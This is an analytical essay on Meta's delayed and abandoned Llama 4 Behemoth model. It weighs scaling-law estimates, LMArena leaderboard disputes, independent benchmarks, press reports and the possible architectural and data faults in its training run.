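# Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth delay as evidence about the returns to pretraining

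## What Behemoth was and how large a step in scale it took

Llama 4 Behemoth is a large language model, the largest in Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta announced it in April 2025, postponed its launch in May, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, and never released it. Many commentators read the delay as a sign that making models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains. Others blamed execution failure, meaning faults in this model's design, data or management. The underlying question is whether one delayed model is enough evidence that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, has stopped bringing such gains.

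Judging that requires some idea of how much better Behemoth should have been than its predecessor. By a rough estimate from the published numbers, the expected improvement was small.

### Pretraining, post-training and reasoning

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during pretraining. The network receives an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly. The average error is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

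*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the previous generation, explains that pretraining produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then apply methods such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high score.

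Developers make reasoning models by using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. This gave them a second way to use computing power, alongside pretraining, and changed the standard by which people judged pretraining. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the model scored 36.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition. That was a large gain over its predecessor GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%, but well below the small reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 87.3%.

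GPT-4.5 did not settle the debate about pretraining. Late in 2024, anonymous employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already complained of disappointing gains from their next large models, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of press reports. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) cited observers who saw the same slowdown in GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, arguing that the model matched the company's projections from earlier models.

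### The scaling law

Projections of this kind rest on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the final losses. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

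L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

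Doubling N cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling D cuts the data penalty by 18%, while E stays constant. Because each doubling removes a fixed proportion of a shrinking penalty, equal multiples of compute produce smaller and smaller drops in loss. Doubling both N and D takes four times the compute. Starting from a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest before Behemoth, the first quadrupling of compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.024, the second by 0.020 and the third by 0.016.

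The scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns, and seeing them is not evidence against it. If scaling broke down, the loss would be higher than the formula predicts. A critic might instead accept the prediction but argue that so small a drop in loss is not worth the money, or that lower loss no longer brings useful abilities. A delayed launch is compatible with any of these three complaints.

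Meta had good reason to trust such forecasts. For Llama 3, its researchers trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP each, extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and chose 405 billion parameters as close to the best size. They also forecast that model's score on a benchmark of school science questions, extrapolating across four orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast was slightly too low. Meta had therefore found that the trend held one generation before Behemoth, at not much less compute.

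### What Meta announced

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth. All three use a mixture of experts, a design new to the Llama family. In a dense network such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts divides parts of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and routes each token to only a few of them. In Maverick's expert layers, for example, each token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 routed experts. The parameters that a given token uses, called active parameters, are therefore far fewer than the total.

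Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as a model with 288 billion active parameters, 16 experts and nearly two trillion parameters in total. Meta pretrained it on 32,000 GPUs and described an overall data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice the size of Llama 3's.

Meta presented Behemoth mainly as a teacher for the smaller models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from the probabilities the larger model assigns to all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single actual next token used in ordinary pretraining. Meta trained Maverick on both while Behemoth was still training, and reported substantial gains in quality. Behemoth could therefore justify some of its cost even if Meta never released it.

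The company also said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Meta ran these tests itself, on a model still in training that no outsider could obtain. The scores also don't isolate the effect of pretraining. According to the same announcement, Meta threw out 95% of its example answers for post-training to keep only the most useful, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. That work could have contributed as much to the mathematics scores as the size of the base model did.

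### The size of the step

Training compute follows from the published figures. For each token a network performs about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more on the backward pass, which works out the adjustments. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the standard approximation of 6 × N × D. For a mixture of experts, N is the active count, the convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows in its own comparison of models. Behemoth then comes to

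6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train notable models, lists the same figure as a preliminary estimate. It used the same inputs, parameter count and dataset size, so its estimate does not independently confirm the figure.

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. Behemoth therefore used about 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. The table applies the original Chinchilla fit to the three models, treating Behemoth's active parameters as a dense network. Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

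| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.152 | 1.926 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 0.046 | 0.083 | 1.819 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 0.052 | 0.069 | 1.811 |

The predicted drop in loss from Llama 3.1 405B to Behemoth is 0.008. Behemoth gains from more training data but loses part of that gain because it uses fewer parameters per token. The drop raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 16.2% to 16.4%. The predicted drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the previous generation's step, is about thirteen times as large.

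To get a rough sense of what this means for test scores, we can use Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model four times its size that was trained with the same compute on far less text. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. At the same ratio, a drop of 0.008 would correspond to about one point. This is only a rough estimate, because test scores do not move in simple proportion to loss. But users might well not notice a gain of about a point, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

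Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times the figure for Behemoth. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's dataset above 10^26 FLOP. Behemoth was too small to show what happens to the returns from pretraining at that scale.

### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest step in the calculation is treating a sparse network as a dense one of the same active size. Meta said that a mixture of experts gives higher quality for the same training compute, and most later research supports this. Hoffmann and colleagues had cited early work in which the advantage faded as models grew, but they noted that this work held the number of training tokens fixed and might have underestimated the benefit. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found sparse models more efficient at every size tested. One of its sparse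 models, with 0.8 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, matched a dense model of 6.1 billion. The sparse model used under 5% of its parameters for each token, while Behemoth used about 14%, so the sevenfold advantage does not directly apply to Behemoth.

Maverick shows how far off the dense assumption can be. It has 17 billion active parameters, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public material, puts its training data at about 22 trillion tokens. That implies about a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula predicts a loss of 1.90, closer to Llama 2's than to the 405B model's. Yet in Meta's tests of the base models, Maverick scored 85.5% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.2%. Distillation and better data must account for some of the difference between the prediction and the result, but nobody outside Meta can say how much.

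A generous estimate counts all two trillion of Behemoth's parameters as if every token used them. The formula then predicts a drop of 0.033 from Llama 3.1 405B, which is four times the first estimate but still less than a third of the drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. If the formula holds at all, the true drop is probably between 0.008 and 0.033. Sparsity should not change the diminishing returns themselves. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts can mainly change the constants in the law and leave its exponents alone.

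Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, but Behemoth's data mixture has 60 times as many tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was faulty, because the optimisation had stopped too early and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the formula again. With their values, and again treating Behemoth as dense, the predicted drop shrinks to about 0.001, because the data penalty is already so small at this scale that doubling the tokens barely helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reproduces the original values. Both versions of the formula describe loss on one collection of text, whereas Meta changed its data between generations and added images and video. They therefore indicate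 only the rough size of the improvement to expect from scale alone, not the loss Meta measured.

Meta never stated how many tokens Behemoth processed. The figure of 30 trillion describes the overall mixture, and *The Llama 4 Herd* warns against confusing it with the count for a single model. Scout processed about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick about 22 trillion. Behemoth's count can't be calculated from the hardware figures because Meta did not say how long the run lasted. At the reported speed of 390 trillion operations per second on each of 32,000 GPUs, 30 trillion tokens would take about seven weeks. If Behemoth processed as many tokens as Maverick, its training compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as that of Llama 3.1 405B. If it processed as many as Scout, its training compute was 1.8 times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

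## What public tests and press reports showed

Outsiders never got to test Behemoth. They could test Scout and Maverick, much smaller models that the same team built and Meta released for download. Those tests produced measurements, and many testers were disappointed in the models. Newspapers later reported on Behemoth itself, citing anonymous sources, but the reports contained hardly any measurements.

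### Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

The first controversy arose on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then, ignoring ties,

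P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method accounts for each opponent's strength, unlike a plain count of wins. By the formula, voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. With a 10-point lead, the figure is 51%, so models with very similar appeal can rank several places apart.

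Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick at launch. That score placed it second, ahead of GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Testers soon noticed that Meta had released a different model.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests. It said Meta should have made clear that the model had been customised to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site also changed its policies and added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

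Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many custom variants, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena had not specifically forbidden them. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later acknowledged that the company had submitted a version optimised for the leaderboard.

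In the published contests, the custom version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the custom version fell only from second to fifth, so most of its advantage must have come from something else voters liked, perhaps its tone. The public version's 32nd place is also an imperfect measure of ability. The Decoder noted that Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same list.

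The two versions of Maverick very probably shared a base model, since Meta described the custom one as a variant optimised for conversation. If so, the thirty-place gap in their rankings came from differences in post-training and is not evidence about the returns to pretraining.

### Private testing

Meta had also tested many unreleased models on LMArena. Singh and colleagues sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous entries to their makers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. LMArena published scores only for models that their makers later released, so a developer could enter many versions and make only the best one public.

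Picking the best of many entries inflates a score even if all of them are equally good. Because the number of votes is limited, each score contains some random error, and the highest score is likely to be one that the error raised. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs.

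LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the difference between the identical entries was statistical noise. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also rejected a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found far larger gains, because the result depended on the assumed spread between variants. Their paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

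Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, as LMArena says, but a developer who tests many variants also finds the one that voters actually like best, and that advantage does not fade. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Willison objected that the arrangement rewards developers for gaming the system and hides how their other attempts performed. Maverick's users did not get the benefit, because the version that voters liked was not the one they could download.

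Singh and colleagues also showed how far post-training can raise such scores. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and increased the share that came from LMArena from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so the gain might not carry over to the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. The team had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so it could not say how much Meta gained from testing them.

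### LeCun's remark

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account matches what happened on LMArena and suggests that the practice extended beyond it.

Some critics had alleged in April 2025 that Meta trained on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". LeCun's remark is a different charge and does not contradict that denial.

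LeCun knew the company well, but another part of it built Llama 4, and he had long argued that language models would never reach human-level reasoning. His remark still matters for Behemoth because Meta published Behemoth's only known scores in the same announcement as Scout's and Maverick's. If the team chose a different version for each test, Behemoth's April scores may not describe any single model.

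### Independent tests of Scout and Maverick

Tests by outsiders on the downloadable models avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, first gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36 on an index of seven tests. GPT-4o had 50 and the latest version of DeepSeek's V3 had 53. Artificial Analysis then began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had previously rejected. Maverick gained one point and Scout gained seven, which is more than half of the original 13-point gap between them. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a critical round-up of the launch, objected that Artificial Analysis had confirmed Meta's scores only on benchmarks that Meta had chosen.

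Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 Epoch was tracking when it was released. The table compares Maverick with Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and an OpenAI model released about a week after Maverick.

| Test | Maverick | Llama 3.1 | OpenAI model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's overall index | 132 | 128 | 134 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 67% | 51% | 66% |
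| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 73% | 50% | 87% |
| Aider Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 16% | no result | 32% |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 24% | 21% | 38% |

Maverick was clearly better than Llama 3.1 at science and mathematics but weak at programming, which had become one of the main uses of such models. *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces Meta's own tests of the base models, which also show progress. On the MATH benchmark, Maverick scored 61.2%, against 53.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, and Scout scored 50.3%, against 41.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Maverick also needed far less training compute than the 405B model. The new models were disappointing mostly in comparison with competitors and with Meta's claims.

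Scout and Maverick did poorly on a public test of long documents, although Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens at once and Maverick one million. The test, Fiction.liveBench, asks questions about long stories. Epoch AI explains that a model has to follow the order of events, work out what each character knows and draw conclusions that the text does not state. The test's makers shorten each story to several lengths and test every model at each length. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, Scout 15.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Maverick did no better than Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B.

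Those percentages correspond to 9, 5 and 29 correct answers out of 32. With so few questions, the difference between Maverick and Scout could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over both is too large for that. Some of that lead probably comes from post-training, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and Scout and Maverick are not. The length should not have been a problem for Scout, which Meta had pretrained on sequences of 256,000 tokens.

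Al-Dahle attributed the uneven early results to the outside services that ran the models, which he said needed several days to stabilise their software. Later tests suggest this was not the whole explanation. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models using software from October to December 2025. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer and no model could have seen the material in training. As the documents lengthened from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Maverick's score fell from 86.5% to 63.9% and Scout's from 68.3% to 49.9%. Most models do worse with longer documents, but the score of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model released a few months after Llama 4, fell only from about 97% to 87%.

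This weakness is evidence for execution failure, since other developers' models performed much better on documents of the same length. It is weaker evidence about Behemoth, which had far more active parameters and may not have shared the weakness.

### The Wall Street Journal's report on Behemoth

The Journal reported on 15 May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release to "fall or later". Meta had planned to release the model in April, at its first AI conference for developers, and then moved the internal target to June. As Nusca (2025) noted in *Fortune*, Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the delay was measured against internal plans.

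According to the Journal's sources, engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth significantly, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release. Some feared that it would not match Meta's public claims about it. The sources also spoke of "training challenges". Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4 and were considering major changes in its management. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

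The sources did not say which earlier versions they meant. If they meant Llama 3.1 405B, a small improvement is roughly what the scaling law predicts. If they meant Maverick, the comparison is harder to interpret, since Maverick was itself distilled from Behemoth. "Training challenges" is also vague and could refer to pretraining, post-training or both. The executives' view supports the explanation that Meta executed poorly, but they had a reason to prefer that explanation because replacing a team is easier than replacing a strategy.

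The Journal reported that 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper, from early 2023, had left Meta. They belonged to Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, and a different team developed the later Llama models. The figure therefore shows, at most, that Meta had lost much of the experience behind its first Llama model, not that most of the Llama 4 team had quit.

### The new lab and the end of Behemoth

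Meta began to rebuild its AI organisation within weeks. On 10 June Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had chosen Alexandr Wang to lead a new effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Wang was the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang as chief AI officer. On 30 June it gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by Wang.

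Two weeks later, on 14 July, the New York Times reported in *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* that Wang and a few other leaders of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favor of a closed model, whose weights Meta would not release. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Its sources also said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that testing stopped when the new lab began work.

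A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, that the company's position on open-source AI was "unchanged" and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models. The spokesperson also said that in the past Meta had not released everything it developed, but did not address Behemoth's performance.

The Times report rules out the simple explanation that Meta ran out of time or computing power before finishing training. It also makes the final decision harder to interpret, because Meta's new leaders had not built Behemoth and were considering a different business strategy, under which they might have dropped even a fairly good open model. The poor internal results explain why Meta delayed the release in the spring, but they may be only part of the reason Meta never released the model.

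In August Meta divided MSL into four units, for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. Notebookcheck reported that the company had abandoned Behemoth after disappointing tests and that Wang's team had started over. LeCun, who now reported to Wang, later said that Zuckerberg had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" after Llama 4 (Small, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, 2026). By December people familiar with Meta's plans were telling Bloomberg that the company's next model might be closed (*Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model*, 2025).

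Much of the coverage of Behemoth repeats reporting by the Journal and the Times. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) and Nusca's piece summarise the Journal, and TechCrunch's article summarises the Times, so they add little independent confirmation. The two newspapers agree that Behemoth disappointed people inside Meta, and the company never denied it. But the newspapers' sources were all anonymous, and none gave a score or described a test.

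Meta has not published Behemoth's weights, its final benchmark results or its loss curve, the record of how the loss fell during pretraining. The loss curve would be the most useful, because researchers at Meta could compare it with a forecast from smaller training runs. A loss well above the forecast would suggest a faulty pretraining run or a breakdown of the scaling law, while a match would make both unlikely.

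## What may have gone wrong in the training run

Behemoth's loss curve is not public, and the most detailed public account of its training is a post-mortem by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blamed what they called a "failed run" on chunked attention, expert choice routing, the quality of the pretraining data, and the way Meta scaled up its experiments. The article appeared on 11 July, three days before the New York Times reported that Meta might abandon the model. The writers cite unnamed people inside Meta about the company's data centres, but they do not say where their information about the training run comes from, and they often write "we believe" when discussing it.

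### Chunked attention

Attention is the part of a language model that brings in information from the surrounding text when the model processes a token. In ordinary causal attention, the model compares each token only with itself and earlier tokens. A text of T tokens then has T(T + 1)/2 pairs to compare, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Long texts therefore take a great deal of computation, and Meta wanted Llama 4 to handle millions of tokens.

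Chunked attention divides the text into fixed blocks and compares tokens only within a block. Hugging Face's *Llama4*, the documentation for the released models' code, gives a default block length of 8,192 tokens. In a text of 256,000 tokens, blocks of that length cut the number of token pairs to about 3% of the number without blocks.

The drawback of chunked attention appears at the boundaries between blocks. Modular's developer documentation for *ChunkedCausalMask* illustrates Llama 4's method with blocks of four tokens. When the model processes token 4, it can use tokens 1 to 3. Token 5 starts a new block, so the model can't use any earlier tokens when processing it. With the real block length of 8,192 tokens, the same thing happens at token 8,193. If a proof defines a variable at token 8,190 and uses it at token 8,193, a chunked layer cannot connect the two.

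By default, every fourth layer in the released code (12 of 48) uses ordinary attention over the whole text. Patel and colleagues argue that this was not enough.

They prefer sliding windows, which other developers use to save the same work. With a window of 8,192 tokens, the model at token 8,193 could use tokens 2 to 8,192, and the context would never suddenly empty. Each added layer also extends the reach of a sliding window. After one layer, token 2 carries information from token 1, which the next layer can pass to token 8,193. Adding chunked layers doesn't extend their reach, because their boundaries all fall in the same places.

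A later model suggests that restricting most layers to nearby text is not a mistake in itself. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts with the same three-to-one pattern as Llama 4, but with sliding windows in place of blocks. They chose the pattern mainly because it works well on long texts. Their model differs from Llama 4 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the blocks hurt Meta's model.

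Chunked attention does the most harm to long chains of reasoning. Sirovatka and colleagues note that reasoning models now produce tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens before they answer. A chain of 50,000 tokens would cross six block boundaries, and an early step might matter at any later point. Chunked attention could therefore have made Behemoth a poor foundation for a reasoning model. But it is identical to ordinary attention on texts shorter than 8,192 tokens, so it can't explain weak answers to short questions.

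Meta's own material confirms part of this. Its announcement describes the alternating layers but doesn't mention blocks, though the public code gives the block length. In a Hugging Face thread started by vanshils, *Does LLama4 have chunked attention in generation phase ?*, an account belonging to Meta's Llama organisation confirmed that the models also use chunked attention while generating text. This material concerns Scout and Maverick. Behemoth probably had the same design, but SemiAnalysis is the only source for that.

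### Expert choice routing

In a mixture of experts, a component called the router scores every token against every expert. Most developers use token choice: each token goes to the K experts with the highest scores for it. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed the selection. In their method, which they developed at Google, each expert receives the N tokens that score highest for that expert. To keep the total work the same for T tokens and E experts,

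N = K × T / E

With 8 tokens, 4 experts and one expert per token, N = 1 × 8 / 4 = 2. The table shows both methods applied to a sentence from Zhou and colleagues' diagram, with made-up scores.

| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Token choice | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B | B |
| like | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | none |
| to | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | C | B and C |
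| play | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | none |
| soccer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | A |
| in | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | C | C and D |
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | C | D |
| field | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A | A |

Under token choice, expert A receives four tokens and expert D none. If the experts sit on different GPUs, the other GPUs have to wait for A's. Expert D also learns nothing from this sentence. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but Zhou and colleagues still found some experts 20% to 40% over capacity. The surplus tokens went unprocessed.

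Expert choice gives every expert exactly two tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it reached the same prediction error as token choice in less than half the training steps. Their largest model averaged 92.6% on 11 language tasks, against 90.3% for the better of two token-choice versions. These results gave Meta good reason to consider the method.

This routing causes a problem when the model generates text. In the table, expert A takes "soccer" and "field" and leaves out "play". If the sentence ended in "rain" instead of "field", and "rain" scored 0.40 for expert A, the expert would take "soccer" and "play". The routing of the fourth word therefore depends on the eighth. The whole sentence is available in training, but a model generating text must process "play" before the eighth word exists, so it cannot reproduce the selection it was trained with.

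Zhou and colleagues themselves warned that the method might not suit text generation. It fits other kinds of model better. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right.

Expert choice can also leak information about later text into training. If expert A leaves out "play", at least two other tokens must have scored higher, which hints at the words to come. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) measures this leak as the minimum number of bits of advance information a router would need to make the same selections one token at a time. Plain token choice needs none. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) puts the maximum leak at more than 50 bits per token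 for a model with nine mixture-of-experts layers that uses 2 of 16 experts per token. By comparison, fewer than 18 bits are enough to identify any of the 202,048 tokens in Llama 4's vocabulary.

A real model may use far less than the maximum. The same researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with expert choice and varied how many tokens the experts chose from. With groups of 512 tokens, the loss fell abnormally low, and shuffling the tokens removed the effect. Groups of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens showed no such drop. Patel and colleagues give 128,000 tokens as an example group size for a large training run. If Meta's groups were that big, the leak was probably small, and the mismatch between training and generation was the more serious problem.

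Even a small leak would make the training records harder to interpret. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) explains that leaks improve training and validation loss and become visible only when the model generates text freely. Behemoth's loss curve could therefore have matched Meta's forecast even if the run had a fault.

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched Behemoth from expert choice to token choice partway through the run. They describe such a switch as normal for models that start with expert choice, but say it left Behemoth "meaningfully worse" than a model trained with token choice throughout. Some loss of performance is plausible because, in the example, "play" would suddenly go to expert A, which had been learning from a different selection of tokens. But Patel and colleagues don't say when Meta made the switch or how much performance fell.

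They also argue that expert choice harms generalisation because some tokens get more processing than others. But when Zhou and colleagues limited each token to two experts, average accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that uneven processing helps. Their tasks mostly involved classifying text, so the result may not apply to a model that generates text.

Public evidence for the switch is thin. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling Accelerating Llama 4 MoE Inference* states that the released Scout and Maverick use token choice, but that would be true whether or not Meta had trained Behemoth differently. An update to PyTorch's training software, tianyu-l's *dp2ep Expert Parallel* (2025), mentions an earlier demonstration with expert choice. PyTorch began at Meta, so the company's engineers probably knew the method, but the update doesn't mention Behemoth. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*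 (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh repeated a rumour that expert choice explained Llama 4's weakness. The rumour may have come from SemiAnalysis, and Dwarkesh admitted not fully understanding why such a small deviation would matter so much.

### The training data

The third fault concerns the training data. Patel and colleagues report that Meta had relied on public data such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and switched to its own web crawler during the run. They consider such a crawler better in general, but they write that Meta had not tested its cleaning process at this scale and that the team struggled to filter the new pages and remove duplicates.

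Duplicates matter because the scaling law treats every token as new. A page that appears many times uses compute each time but teaches the model less and less, and the model may end up memorising it. Patel and colleagues add that Meta, unlike OpenAI and DeepSeek, did not use YouTube, where lecture transcripts contain many explanations.

Changing the data partway through a training run is not a mistake in itself. Sirovatka and colleagues switched data mixtures several times while training Trinity Large, and the loss never spiked. If the SemiAnalysis account is right, Meta's mistake was switching to data it had not yet learned to clean.

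Meta has confirmed none of this, and the account gets the amount of data wrong. Patel and colleagues write that Llama 3 405B used 15 trillion tokens and that Behemoth needed "3-4x order of magnitude" more. Three orders of magnitude more would be 15,000 trillion tokens, about 500 times the figure Meta announced. They probably meant three to four times as many, or 45 to 60 trillion, but this doesn't fit Meta's "more than 30 trillion" well either. Both figures could be right if Behemoth was trained on much of the data more than once. Its training compute would then have been two to three times that of Llama 3.1 405B, which is still a modest increase.

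### Scaling up the experiments

Developers usually test a design choice with an ablation, an experiment that changes one thing to measure its effect. They then repeat the test on larger and larger models, because a change that helps a small model can hurt a big one. Sirovatka and colleagues, for example, trained models of 6 billion and 26 billion parameters to check their data, design and training method before building their 400-billion-parameter model.

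Patel and colleagues say that researchers on the Llama 4 team pursued competing directions, that nobody had the authority to choose between them, and that some design choices went into the model without proper ablations. This would explain why the team didn't catch the other faults.

According to Meta's announcement, the company changed a great deal at once. Besides moving to a mixture of experts, it trained Llama 4 on text, images and video together from the start and used a new arrangement of attention layers. It also prepared carefully in some respects, developing MetaP, a technique for choosing settings such as learning rates, and finding that good settings carried over to models of different sizes and to longer training runs. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether a design such as expert choice also carries over.

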